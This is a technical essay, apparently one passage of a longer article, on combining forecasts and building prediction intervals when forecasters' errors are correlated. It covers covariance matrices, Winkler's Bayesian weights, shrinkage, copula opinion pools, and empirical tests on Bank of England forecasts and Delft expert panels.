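Residuals tend to be smaller than real forecast errors because the model's parameters were chosen to fit the same data. An interval based on residuals also assumes that the model is correct, which freerangestats.info gives as the main reason statistical prediction intervals contain the actual outcome less often than they should. The correlation between residuals can be misleading too. If two models rely on the same assumption and it later fails, both will have an error that didn't appear in their residuals.

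Suppose the residuals of two models have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.7. The estimated variance of the models' average is then 0.85. If a failed assumption adds a shared error with a variance of 0.5, the true variance becomes 1.35 and the correlation rises to 0.8. A 95% interval based on the estimated variance then covers only 88% of outcomes. More careful calculation from the same residuals can't correct this, but errors from forecasts of data the models had not seen would at least include past failures of this kind.

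Adjusting for the correlation between models also does not test the models themselves. In *Do we need to check residual diagnostics for time series forecast combinations*, another forum thread, a user of the fable package asks whether its adjustment makes the usual tests unnecessary. The replies explain that those tests check for correlation between one model's residuals at different dates, while the adjustment accounts for correlation between different models' residuals at the same date.

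### The combined forecast's own errors

With fixed weights and a common set of past outcomes, estimating all these correlations is unnecessary. The combined error at date $t$ is $e_{c,t}=\sum_i w_i e_{i,t}$, and its average over the $T$ dates is $\bar e_c=\sum_i w_i\bar e_i$. Subtracting gives

$$e_{c,t}-\bar e_c=\sum_i w_i\,(e_{i,t}-\bar e_i).$$

Squaring both sides, adding over the dates and dividing by $T-1$ gives

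$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t}(e_{c,t}-\bar e_c)^2=\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\,\hat\Sigma_{ij}=w'\hat\Sigma w .$$

The left side is the ordinary sample variance of the combined forecast's past errors. The two calculations therefore give exactly the same number, whatever the distribution of the errors. Four quarters of invented errors illustrate this:

| Quarter | Forecaster A's error | Forecaster B's error | Error of their average |
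|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each forecaster's errors have a variance of 10/3, and the covariance between the two forecasters' errors is 9/3, so the correlation is 0.9. With equal weights, $w'\hat\Sigma w$ is ¼ × (10/3 + 10/3 + 2 × 9/3) = 3.17. The last column's variance is 9.5/3, which is also 3.17.

An equally weighted average needs only one estimate, the variance of its own error, so the individual correlations don't have to be estimated. Fifty forecasters have 1,225 of them, which would be very hard to estimate from 40 quarters. If the average's errors are normal and unrelated over time, 40 quarters determine their standard deviation to within about 11%, however many forecasters there are. An interval that uses this estimate should be ±2.02 standard deviations, slightly wider than ±1.96.

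The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ compares only errors about the same outcome, so it doesn't measure how a combined forecast's errors are related from one period to the next. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) shows that this relationship can be strong, and proposes adding a fraction of the latest combined error to the next forecast. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example, adding half the latest error reduces the error variance by a quarter.

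### When the matrix adds something

Modelling $\Sigma$ is useful when the past combined errors came from conditions that no longer hold, most clearly when the components' variances change over time. Suppose the errors of the five forecasters in our example have always had a standard deviation of 1, but a crisis raises it to 1.5 and their own models' estimates rise to match. Combining the new standard deviations with the old correlation of 0.7 gives an interval of ±2.56. An interval based on the average's past errors would still be ±1.71 and would now cover only 81% of outcomes. SAS and fable both take current standard deviations from the component models for this reason, so the variances they report can differ from the variance of the combined forecast's past errors.

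Changing weights also make the published record of combined errors unsuitable, because those errors reflect the old weights. Applying today's weights to each forecaster's past errors solves this. The matrix does so automatically, but recalculating the combined errors works equally well if the forecasters have records covering the same periods.

Estimation is harder when forecasters join or leave the panel. Take the panel of six from an earlier section, in which five forecasters have error correlations of 0.7 and the sixth has errors unrelated to theirs. When the sixth leaves, the variance of the average rises from 0.56 to 0.76. A 95% interval based on the six-member average's past errors would still be ±1.46 and would cover only 91% of outcomes. Recalculating the past averages without her corrects this. A newcomer has no past errors to use, so we have to assume her variance and correlations,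 for instance by supposing that she resembles the existing members.

If no period includes all the forecasters, an analyst can estimate each correlation from the dates that each pair has in common. The identity then no longer holds, and the resulting matrix may even contain correlations that cannot all hold at once. For example, if forecaster A's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with both B's and C's, then the correlation between B's and C's errors must be at least 0.62, but an estimate from a different period could easily be 0.5. If each forecaster's error variance is 1 and the weights on A, B and C are −9, 5 and 5, that matrix gives the combined forecast an error variance of −6. Equal weights would still give a positive variance, but any method that searches for the lowest variance would favor weights that give a negative one.

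### Winkler's solution

So far the weights have been given. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Robert Winkler derived both the weights and the interval from Bayes' theorem, by treating the forecasts as evidence about the outcome. Suppose the forecasters' errors are jointly normal with mean zero and a known matrix $\Sigma$, and the person combining their forecasts has no other information. If the outcome is $y$, the probability density of the forecasts $f$ is proportional to

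$$\exp\left\{-\tfrac12\,(f-ye)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-ye)\right\},$$

where $e$ without a subscript is a column of $n$ ones and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma$. The exponent is quadratic in $y$, so the distribution of the outcome given the forecasts is normal. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

$$m^*=\frac{e'\Sigma^{-1}f}{e'\Sigma^{-1}e},\qquad \sigma^{*2}=\frac{1}{e'\Sigma^{-1}e}.$$

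The mean is a weighted average of the forecasts with weights $w^*=\Sigma^{-1}e/(e'\Sigma^{-1}e)$. This is also the minimum-variance combination of Bates and Granger, as Mitchell (2013) points out in *The Recalibrated and Copula Opinion Pools*. For our five forecasters, the weights are equal and the variance is 0.76, as before.

Winkler also covers the case in which $\Sigma$ is unknown. The person combining the forecasts can estimate it from past errors or give it a prior distribution, which describes their beliefs about $\Sigma$ before they see the forecasts. The normal distribution then becomes a t distribution with the same mean but heavier tails. Its 95% interval extends 2.23 times the scale parameter on each side of the mean with 10 degrees of freedom and 2.09 times with 20, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution. The t distribution approaches the normal as the amount of data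 grows.

The current forecasts can't improve the prior for $\Sigma$ because each expert supplies only one estimate, as Merrick, van Dorp and Singh explain in *Analysis of Correlated Expert Judgments from Extended Pairwise Comparisons*. In a study of ferry accidents, they avoided this problem by asking each captain many related questions and using the answers to estimate how the captains' judgments were correlated.

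### When a high correlation helps

Winkler's abstract describes the combined distribution as "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". Two forecasters of unequal accuracy show how sensitive it can be. With $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for their standard deviations, the formulas become

$$w_1^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2},\qquad \sigma^{*2}=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

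Let the accurate forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the weaker forecaster's a standard deviation of 2.

| Error correlation | Weight of the accurate forecaster | Weight of the weaker forecaster | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 1.94 | −0.94 | 0.08 |

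The variance rises at first, as it does for equal forecasters, and then falls. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) state in *The forecast combination puzzle* that one of the two weights becomes negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here.

A high correlation helps because the gap between the two forecasts can then be used to estimate the error they share. At a correlation of 0.9, the weaker forecaster's error is on average 1.8 times the accurate forecaster's. If the accurate forecast for inflation is 1.8% and the weaker one is 2.3%, the accurate forecast is probably too high by about 0.57 times the gap, or 0.29 points. The combined forecast is therefore 1.51%, with a 95% interval of ±1.44 points, compared with ±1.96 points for the accurate forecaster alone.

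This only works if we know the correlation. Suppose we estimate it as 0.9 and use the weights of 1.57 and −0.57, but the true correlation is $\rho$. The variance of the combined error is then $3.78-3.59\rho$. The table compares this choice with a more cautious one, which assumes a correlation of 0.8 and uses weights of 1.33 and −0.33 with an interval of ±1.75.

| True correlation | Variance, assuming 0.9 | Coverage, assuming 0.9 | Variance, assuming 0.8 | Coverage, assuming 0.8 |
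|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 95.0% | 0.62 | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 87.2% | 0.80 | 95.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.26 | 80.2% | 0.98 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 69.5% | 1.33 | 87.1% |

If the true correlation is below 0.77, the supposedly optimal combination is less accurate than the more accurate forecaster alone, yet its interval is 26% narrower than hers. Misestimating the correlation by this much is common with short histories. When 20 past forecasts give an estimate of 0.9, a 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.76 to 0.96, and with 40 it runs from 0.82 to 0.95. Assuming 0.8 loses little if the correlation is 0.9 and prevents most of the damage if it isn't.

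### The cost of estimating weights

Estimated weights become less reliable as the number of forecasters grows. Since the weights sum to 1, we can write the combined error as

$$e_c=e_1-\sum_{j\ge2}w_j\,(e_1-e_j).$$

Choosing the weights that minimize the variance of the combined forecast's past errors is a regression of one forecaster's errors on the $n-1$ differences between her errors and the others'. A regression always fits some of the noise in its data, which makes the combined forecast's past errors look too small and its predictions of new outcomes worse.

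For unbiased, jointly normal errors that are unrelated over time, both effects follow from standard regression theory. If $\sigma^{*2}$ is the variance with the true best weights, then on average

$$\text{estimated variance}=\sigma^{*2}\,\frac{T-n+1}{T},\qquad \text{actual variance}=\sigma^{*2}\,\frac{T-1}{T-n},$$

where the estimate divides the sum of squared past errors by $T$. The next table applies this to forecasters who, as in our example, all have standard deviations of 1 and correlations of 0.7. The best weights are in fact equal, but the person combining the forecasts doesn't know this.

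| Forecasters | Past outcomes | Variance with equal weights | Estimated variance with fitted weights | Actual variance with fitted weights | Approximate coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 86% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 91% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 94% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 70% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 86% |
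| 10 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 92% |

With 20 past outcomes, fitting weights for five forecasters loses nearly all the benefit of combining them, and fitting weights for ten is worse than picking one forecaster at random. If there are at least as many forecasters as past outcomes, some set of weights usually makes the past combined errors zero, or at least constant, so the estimated variance is useless. SAS treats estimated weights as known, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty in the weights.

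For two forecasts, Claeskens and colleagues show where the extra variance comes from. If the estimated weight is independent of the current forecasts, the variance of the combined error equals its value at the average weight plus

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{Var}(e_1-e_2).$$

The added term is larger when the weight is less certain or the forecasts differ more. When the weight and the forecasts come from the same data and are correlated, the combination can be biased even if both forecasts are unbiased, although this bias was negligible in the simulations.

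Those simulations combined two forecasts of an artificial series, using 30 past observations to estimate the weights, with a million repetitions for each setting. When the two forecasts were equally accurate or nearly so, the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance 3–4% higher than the simple average did. When accuracy differed most, these weights gave an error variance about 15% lower than the simple average. Weights that ignored the correlation lowered it by 14% in that case, and raised it by at most about 1% when the forecasts were equally accurate.

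### Steadier weights

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, applied Winkler's formula to four well-known econometric models' forecasts of American output between 1971 and 1982. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, so small changes in the estimates changed the weights greatly. In one extreme case, $\Sigma$ was estimated from only five past quarters, and the estimated weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four forecasts of growth lay between 3.3% and 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%.

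Varying the number of past quarters between 5 and 20 made little difference overall, and even with 20 the simple average was better in seven of eight comparisons. Clemen and Winkler tried several ways of stabilizing the weights:

- Keeping the combined forecast between the lowest and highest component forecasts reduced the average squared error by 7%.
- Setting all correlations to zero when choosing the weights reduced it by 17%, about as much as using the simple average.
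- Pulling the estimate of $\Sigma$ towards a matrix with equal variances and a correlation of 0.7 between every pair also did about as well as the simple average.

This last method is a form of shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards a simpler one. With $\Sigma_0$ for the equal-correlation matrix, Clemen and Winkler used

$$\Sigma^*=\left[\frac{\alpha\,\Sigma_0^{-1}+T\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}}{\alpha+T}\right]^{-1}.$$

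The assumption of equal correlations counts as much as $\alpha$ past observations. With $\alpha=20$ and 20 past quarters, the assumption and the data count equally. As $\alpha$ grows, the weights approach equality. The table gives the average squared errors for nominal output growth, which includes inflation.

| Quarters ahead | Simple average | Winkler's weights, from past errors alone | Weights that ignore correlation | Winkler's weights with shrinkage, α = 20 |
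|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 18.4 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 31.9 | 34.6 | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 47.9 | 76.5 | 50.9 | 53.6 |

Two later papers examine the same difficulty. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* says the instability of estimated weights is an important reason they perform poorly, and *Combining Forecasts* shows that Winkler's formula is no longer the best rule for two forecasters once their variances and covariances must be estimated. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* suggests another remedy, reporting that adding a fraction of the last combined error made poorly performing optimal-weight combinations competitive.

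Clemen and Winkler's comparison covers point forecasts, and the good results it found from assuming zero correlations don't apply to intervals. Ignoring correlation is sensible when choosing weights because it keeps them positive and, for similarly accurate forecasters, nearly equal. But the variance of the combined forecast's error still depends on the true correlations. With four equally accurate models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, 95% intervals calculated by assuming independence would cover 69% of outcomes. It is safer to choose simple weights and then measure the variance of the combined errors those weights would have produced.

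### A comparison of interval methods

In *Investigating improvements in the accuracy of prediction intervals for combinations of forecasts* (1999), Taylor and Bunn compared three ways of estimating the distribution of a combined forecast's error. The first used theoretical variance formulas, which are hard to derive for combinations because combining forecasts doesn't identify the process that generated the data. The second used the errors observed when fitting the forecasts to past data. The third, their own, applied quantile regression to those fitted errors. To estimate the upper end of a 95% interval, quantile regression fits a curve that should have 97.5% of the errors below it, by penalizing errors above the curve 39 times as heavily as errors below it. They let the curve depend on the lead time, so the interval could widen for more distant forecasts, and they didn't have to assume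 that the errors were normal.

One study simulated data from five processes and combined the forecasts with a simple average, minimum-variance weights and weights from a regression. Quantile regression worked best for the simple average and for non-normal error distributions. It suits the simple average because the average's errors already reflect the correlations between the individual forecasts' errors, and there are no weights to estimate. Real data would be a harder test, because a model can fail on new outcomes in ways that its fitted errors don't show.

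## Modelling dependence with copulas

A covariance matrix describes the dependence between two forecasters' errors with one number, their correlation. That number describes the dependence well enough to calculate the interval around any weighted average of the forecasts if the errors are jointly normal, but it may not if they aren't.

Suppose two forecasters have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Their errors are always the same size, but the signs match only half the time. The correlation is zero, and the variance of their average's error is 0.5, as it would be for independent errors. But the errors cancel completely when the signs differ, and the average is as wrong as each forecaster when they match. The 95% interval for independent errors, ±1.39, therefore covers only 92% of outcomes here, and the correct 95% interval is ±1.64.

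Real panels are less strange, but the dependence between forecasters' errors may still vary. Economists' errors may be small and nearly unrelated in quiet quarters, while in a crisis they all miss in the same direction. A single correlation coefficient averages over both situations.

### Sklar's theorem

A copula is the joint distribution of several numbers that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $F_i$ be the distribution of forecaster $i$'s error, so that $F_i(x)$ is the probability of an error of at most $x$. If the distributions are continuous, a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 states that exactly one copula $C$ satisfies

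$$P(e_1\le x_1,\dots,e_n\le x_n)=C\bigl(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_n(x_n)\bigr).$$

Any joint distribution of the forecasters' errors splits into each forecaster's own error distribution, which describes how large that forecaster's errors are likely to be, and a copula, which describes all the dependence between the errors. An analyst can choose the two parts separately, for instance by combining skewed error distributions with the dependence structure of a multivariate normal distribution.

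The Gaussian copula's only parameters are correlations. The t copula comes from the joint t distribution, which arises when a random factor common to all the forecasters multiplies jointly normal errors. When this factor is large, all the forecasters' errors tend to be large at once. The t copula has a degrees-of-freedom parameter as well as correlations, and the lower it is, the more often extreme errors occur together.

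### When all five forecasters miss badly

In the example of five forecasters with normal errors, we can change only the copula and keep each forecaster's error distribution and the correlation parameter of 0.7. The table shows how often the outcome lies above all five forecasters' intervals or below all five.

| Each forecaster's interval | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
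| 95% | 1 in 240 | 1 in 120 |
| 99% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 670 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 7,300 |

The t copula makes such an event twice as likely at the 95% level and ten times as likely at 99.9%. The gap keeps growing further out. A measure of this is tail dependence, the probability that one forecaster's error exceeds an extreme point of its distribution if another's does, as that point moves ever further out. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives it as zero for the Gaussian copula and as

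$$2\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left[-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\,\right]$$

for a t copula with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, where $T_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of a t variable with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. With 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.7, the result is 39%. Even at a correlation of zero it is 8%.

Large errors can still be dependent when tail dependence is zero. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* warns that some dependence can remain in the tail of a Gaussian copula. If the five errors were independent, all five 95% intervals would miss on the same side once in 51 million forecasts, rather than once in 240.

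Past forecasts rarely show which copula is right. In 40 quarters, we would expect 0.2 such events under the Gaussian copula and 0.3 under the t copula, so most panels' records will contain none.

The choice of copula matters less for a 95% interval around the average. The variance of the average depends only on the errors' variances and correlations, which are almost the same for both copulas, and heavier tails mostly move the endpoints of intervals with higher coverage. If the individual errors also have t distributions with the same degrees of freedom as the t copula, so does their average. Its interval is 0.872 times as wide as a single forecaster's at every coverage level, as it is for normal errors.

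### Simulating the errors together

One use of a copula is to find the distribution of the combined forecast's error when no formula gives it. With a Gaussian copula, the calculation has five steps:

1. Convert each forecaster's past errors to PITs, and convert those to normal scores, so that a PIT of 0.975 becomes 1.96.
2. Estimate the correlations between the forecasters' scores.
3. Draw a set of normal numbers with these correlations, one for each forecaster, and turn them back into probabilities between 0 and 1.
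4. Find the error that each probability corresponds to in that forecaster's current error distribution, and take the weighted average of these errors.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of the averages, added to the combined forecast, are the ends of a 95% interval.

For normal errors, the simulation only reproduces $w'\Sigma w$, which is 0.76 in our example. It is more useful for the forecasters described earlier, who usually miss by at most 0.1 but 4% of the time miss by 10. If their errors are independent, the simulation gives the correct interval, about ±2, whereas averaging the endpoints of their intervals gives only ±0.1.

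The simulation also requires a record of past errors. Like the covariance matrix, it improves on using the combined forecast's own past errors mainly when the forecasters' current error distributions differ from their past ones.

### Forecasts as evidence

Winkler's Bayesian approach treats the forecasts as evidence about the outcome. Copulas can also extend it to forecasts that aren't normally distributed. Wang and colleagues mention one extension, by Franz Palm and Arnold Zellner in 1992, that allows for biased forecasts. Wang and colleagues consider modelling the dependence the hard part of all such methods.

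Jouini and Clemen (1996) model each forecaster's bias and precision with her own distribution, and all the dependence between forecasters with a copula, in *Copula Models for Aggregating Expert Opinions*. Let $G_i$ be the distribution that forecaster $i$ reports for the outcome, $g_i$ its density and $m_i$ its median. Save (2025) gives the derivation in *Decoupled Copula Models*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology.

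It starts with the error of the median, $y-m_i$, and assumes that the forecaster describes this error correctly. The error then has the distribution she reported, shifted so that its median is zero. If the outcome were $y$, she would have reported a median below $m_i$ whenever her error was larger than $y-m_i$, which has probability $1-G_i(y)$. Given $y$, the density of her median at the value she reported is $g_i(y)$.

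The copula density $c$, which is the derivative of $C$ with respect to all its arguments, joins these separate probabilities into one for the whole panel. If the person combining the forecasts has no other information about the outcome, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(y)\;\propto\; c\bigl(1-G_1(y),\dots,1-G_n(y)\bigr)\prod_i g_i(y).$$

The right side must be rescaled so that the total probability is 1. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of the resulting distribution are the ends of the combined interval.

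Jouini and Clemen concentrate on Frank's copula, which has a single parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$C(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\log_\alpha\!\left[1+\frac{(\alpha^{u_1}-1)\cdots(\alpha^{u_n}-1)}{(\alpha-1)^{n-1}}\right].$$

Dependence vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and gets stronger as $\alpha$ falls towards 0. Every pair of forecasters has the same dependence.

Jouini and Clemen designed the method for people who lack past data and have to rely on judgment. To choose $\alpha$, they ask someone who knows the forecasters to imagine two of them answering two questions. That person estimates the probability $p$ that both forecasters' errors are larger on the second question than on the first, or that both are smaller. Kendall's tau, a measure of dependence that isn't affected by the shape of each forecaster's error distribution, is then $2p-1$. For normal errors with a correlation of 0.7, $p$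 is about 75%, Kendall's tau is 0.49 and $\alpha$ is about 0.0036.

Save notices a possible inconsistency in the formula. If the copula describes the dependence between errors rather than medians, its arguments should be $G_i(y)$ instead of $1-G_i(y)$. Frank's copula gives the same result either way for two forecasters, but not for three or more.

### Mitchell's two pools

Mitchell starts from the forecasters' PITs. For any candidate outcome $y$, forecaster $i$'s distribution gives the PIT $z_i=G_i(y)$ that she would have if $y$ occurred. For two forecasters, his recalibrated opinion pool is

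$$p(y)=k\,c(z_1,z_2)\,g_1(y)\,g_2(y),$$

where $k$ makes the total probability 1 and $c$ is now the joint density of the two forecasters' PITs, estimated from past forecasts. An outcome gets more weight if it would produce a pair of PITs that has often occurred before.

This function $c$ corrects two things at once. It can be written as

$$c(z_1,z_2)=c_1(z_1)\,c_2(z_2)\,c^*\bigl(C_1(z_1),C_2(z_2)\bigr),$$

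where $c_i$ is the density of forecaster $i$'s PITs, $C_i$ is the corresponding distribution function, and $c^*$ is a copula density. If a forecaster's distributions are too narrow, her PITs pile up near 0 and 1, and $c_i$ moves probability towards the tails. If both forecasters are calibrated, $c_1$ and $c_2$ equal 1 and only the copula remains. Mitchell calls this simpler version the copula opinion pool, and it is essentially Jouini and Clemen's formula.

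For normal forecasts with a Gaussian copula, the pool gives Winkler's result. Let $u$ be the column of standardized errors $(y-f_i)/\sigma_i$, $R$ their correlation matrix, and $I$ the identity matrix. The copula density is proportional to $\exp\{-\frac12u'(R^{-1}-I)u\}$, and the product of the forecasters' densities is proportional to $\exp\{-\frac12u'u\}$. Multiplying them cancels the identity matrix:

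$$p(y)\;\propto\;\exp\{-\tfrac12\,u'R^{-1}u\}.$$

This is Winkler's expression in standardized form. In our example it gives a variance of 0.76.

If the errors are independent, $c$ equals 1 and the forecasters' densities are multiplied. For normal forecasts, multiplying the densities adds their precisions (the inverses of their variances). Five forecasts with variances of 1 therefore have a combined precision of 5, which is a variance of 0.20. This makes the same mistake as the independence formula, and the 95% interval again covers 68.5% of outcomes.

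The copula pool also takes the reported variances as given, so it passes on any overconfidence. In the earlier case of five forecasters who believe their standard deviation is 0.72 when it is really 1, a Gaussian copula with the right correlation gives an interval of ±1.23. This covers 84% of outcomes, compared with 94% for the linear pool. Winkler's method avoids the problem if the variances in $\Sigma$ come from past errors.

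### Tests on simulated data

Mitchell tested the pools on artificial series in which each value depends on the previous two. Both of his forecasters used only the latest value, in different ways, and both were calibrated. He ran 1,000 simulations of 150 observations for each setting. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which a test at the 5% level found the pool less accurate than the true forecast distribution, so lower is better.

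| Pool | Error correlation 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 100 | 99 | 58 |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 100 | 98 | 49 |
| Multiplied densities | 71 | 48 | 50 |
| Gaussian copula | 60 | 51 | 12 |
| t copula | 62 | 55 | 8 |
| Frank's copula | 60 | 42 | 7 |
| Joe–Clayton copula | 74 | 40 | 3 |

The Joe–Clayton copula has separate parameters for dependence in the lower and upper tails. Mitchell used a version in which the two tails are symmetric when those parameters are equal.

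He concludes that the copula pools perform better as the forecasters' dependence increases, but the value from two periods ago, which both forecasters ignore, also matters less in each successive column. Without it, even the best combination has an error variance about 19% too high in the first column, 12% in the second and 1% in the third. Every pool therefore had a better chance of passing the test in the last column, regardless of its assumption about dependence.

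Comparing the pools within that column is fairer, and the copulas still perform clearly better because their variances are more accurate. By the formulas, at a correlation of 0.67, multiplying the densities gives a variance about 40% too small, and the equally weighted linear pool gives one about 40% too large on average. A Gaussian copula with the right correlation gives a variance within 1% of the correct value.

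The recalibrated pool was rejected in 6% of simulations at that correlation, but Mitchell gave it 10,000 past PITs from each forecaster. It did very badly with smaller samples, and he considers it practical only when there is a lot of data.

### The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

Mitchell then combined the Bank of England's published distributions for inflation with a normal distribution centred on average past inflation. The forecasts covered late 1993 to 2011. The table gives a logarithmic score, where lower is better.

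| Forecast | Current quarter | Two quarters ahead | One year ahead | Seven quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 541 | 1,149 | 1,387 | 2,443 |
| Average past inflation | 1,087 | 1,059 | 1,045 | 1,053 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 684 | 975 | 1,110 | 1,206 |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 541 | 973 | 1,045 | 1,053 |
| Multiplied densities | 490 | 1,050 | 1,237 | 1,297 |
| Gaussian copula | 490 | 1,002 | 1,074 | 1,230 |
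| Joe–Clayton copula | 838 | 1,172 | 964 | 2,169 |

The Joe–Clayton copula did best for forecasts one year ahead. Its fitted tail dependence was 0.76 for outcomes far below the forecasts and 0.15 for outcomes far above them. Mitchell attributes the difference to the recession of 2008–9, when inflation fell well below both forecasts. In that period, the fitted linear pool did best and multiplying the densities did worst. The pool gave the Bank's forecasts a weight of only 3%, and its distributions were too wide at other times.

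The Joe–Clayton copula was also better than the other two pools at predicting whether inflation would exceed 3%. But Mitchell fitted and scored every pool on the same outcomes, which favours flexible copulas, and much of the evidence about the lower tail comes from a single recession.

The results at other horizons are more worrying. For the current quarter, the Joe–Clayton copula scored 838, worse than the 490 from multiplying the densities. Independence is a limiting case of that copula, so with the best parameters for these data it should have scored about 490 or better, and the fitting probably went wrong. Two quarters ahead, both linear pools beat every copula.

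Combining the Bank's forecasts with average past inflation is a useful example because the average contains so little information. Suppose an informed forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 1, while the average's error has a standard deviation of 2 and the average adds nothing to what she knows. If she uses her information fully, the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the best weight on the average is zero. The right copula therefore leaves her forecast unchanged. Multiplying the densities instead treats the average as independent evidence. This reduces the variance from 1 to 0.8, and the resulting 95% interval covers only 90% of outcomes.

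### Expert panels in Delft

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert aggregation with dependence*, tried Jouini and Clemen's method on real experts. Delft University of Technology had run 28 expert panels on subjects such as air pollution, spacecraft and dikes. Each panel had answered both the questions of interest and some test questions with known answers.

For each test question, Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value. They compared the patterns with those that independent experts would produce, using simulations to judge how large a difference chance could explain. They rejected independence at the 5% level in 12 of the 26 panels for which they report a result. Their conclusion says they rejected "the hypothesis of dependence" in about half the cases, but this is a misprint for "independence".

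They considered this weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected, and noted that the panels with clear dependence tended to have more test questions. Their table shows independence rejected in 10 of the 11 panels with at least 19 test questions, but in only 2 of the 15 with fewer. Most of the panels where the test did not reject independence probably had too little data to reveal dependence.

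Kallen and Cooke then used Frank's copula to combine the forecasts within each of two panels. The first panel had eight experts on how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere, with 23 test questions. The average correlation between the experts' above-or-below records was 0.55. The second panel had five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities, with 16 test questions and an average correlation of 0.32.

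The table shows a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a calibrated forecaster would do at least as badly by chance, so higher is better. The information score is higher when the distributions are more concentrated. "Performance weights" are linear-pool weights based on each expert's scores on the test questions.

| Forecast | Dispersion: calibration | Dispersion: information | Rents: calibration | Rents: information |
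|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's copula | 0.0001 | 2.53 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 0.36 | 1.24 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Best single expert | 0.13 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

In the dispersion panel, the copula combination shared the lowest calibration score, 0.0001, with two of the experts. Kallen and Cooke also print the product of the calibration and information scores, which implies a calibration score of 0.001, but that would still be very poor. The copula did better in the rents panel, where its product of calibration and information was 0.028, slightly above the equally weighted pool's 0.025 but far below the best expert's 0.28.

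### What went wrong

Kallen and Cooke point out that the method requires all pairs of experts to be equally dependent, but in the dispersion panel the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. They expect a Gaussian copula, which allows a different correlation for each pair, to do better.

I doubt that assuming equal dependence was the main problem. For equally accurate forecasters with normal errors, this assumption leads to equal weights, and we have seen that the average correlation then gives the right variance. The weights could be better, but the interval doesn't become too narrow.

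Frank's copula itself is a more likely cause. Suppose five forecasters all report the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.7 gives a combined standard deviation of 0.87, while Frank's copula with the same Kendall's tau gives about 0.66. If the true dependence is Gaussian, the 95% interval from Frank's copula would cover only 86% of outcomes. Frank's copula gives too little probability to large errors shared by all the forecasters, and therefore to outcomes far from their forecasts.

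Even so, coverage of 86% would not usually produce a calibration score as low as 0.0001 on 23 questions, so the experts' own distributions must have contributed. On eight of the 23 questions, all eight experts' medians were too low, and on two more they were all too high. Each expert's median was above the true value at most 48% of the time. The formula assumes that each expert's median is unbiased and that her stated uncertainty is correct.

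Multiplying densities makes such faults worse. Kallen and Cooke observe that if one expert gives a value zero probability, so does the combination, whatever the other seven think. A single overconfident expert can therefore rule out the true value. A linear pool still gives the true value some probability if at least one expert does, which helps to explain why equal weights did so much better with the same eight experts.

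### Later tests

Save tested these explanations on a much larger dataset of 47 expert studies from 2006 to 2019, with 446 experts and 548 test questions. His own model corrects each expert's habitual bias and over- or underconfidence, then joins the corrected distributions with a copula. He predicted the answer to each question after fitting the models to the study's other questions.

The next table shows the average distance between the distribution of each method's PITs and a perfectly even one. Zero would be perfect calibration.

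| Method | Distance from perfect calibration |
|---|---|
| Bias correction with a Gaussian copula | 0.018 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.028 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 0.032 |
| Multiplied densities | 0.047 |
| Jouini and Clemen's method, fitted to past errors | 0.079 |

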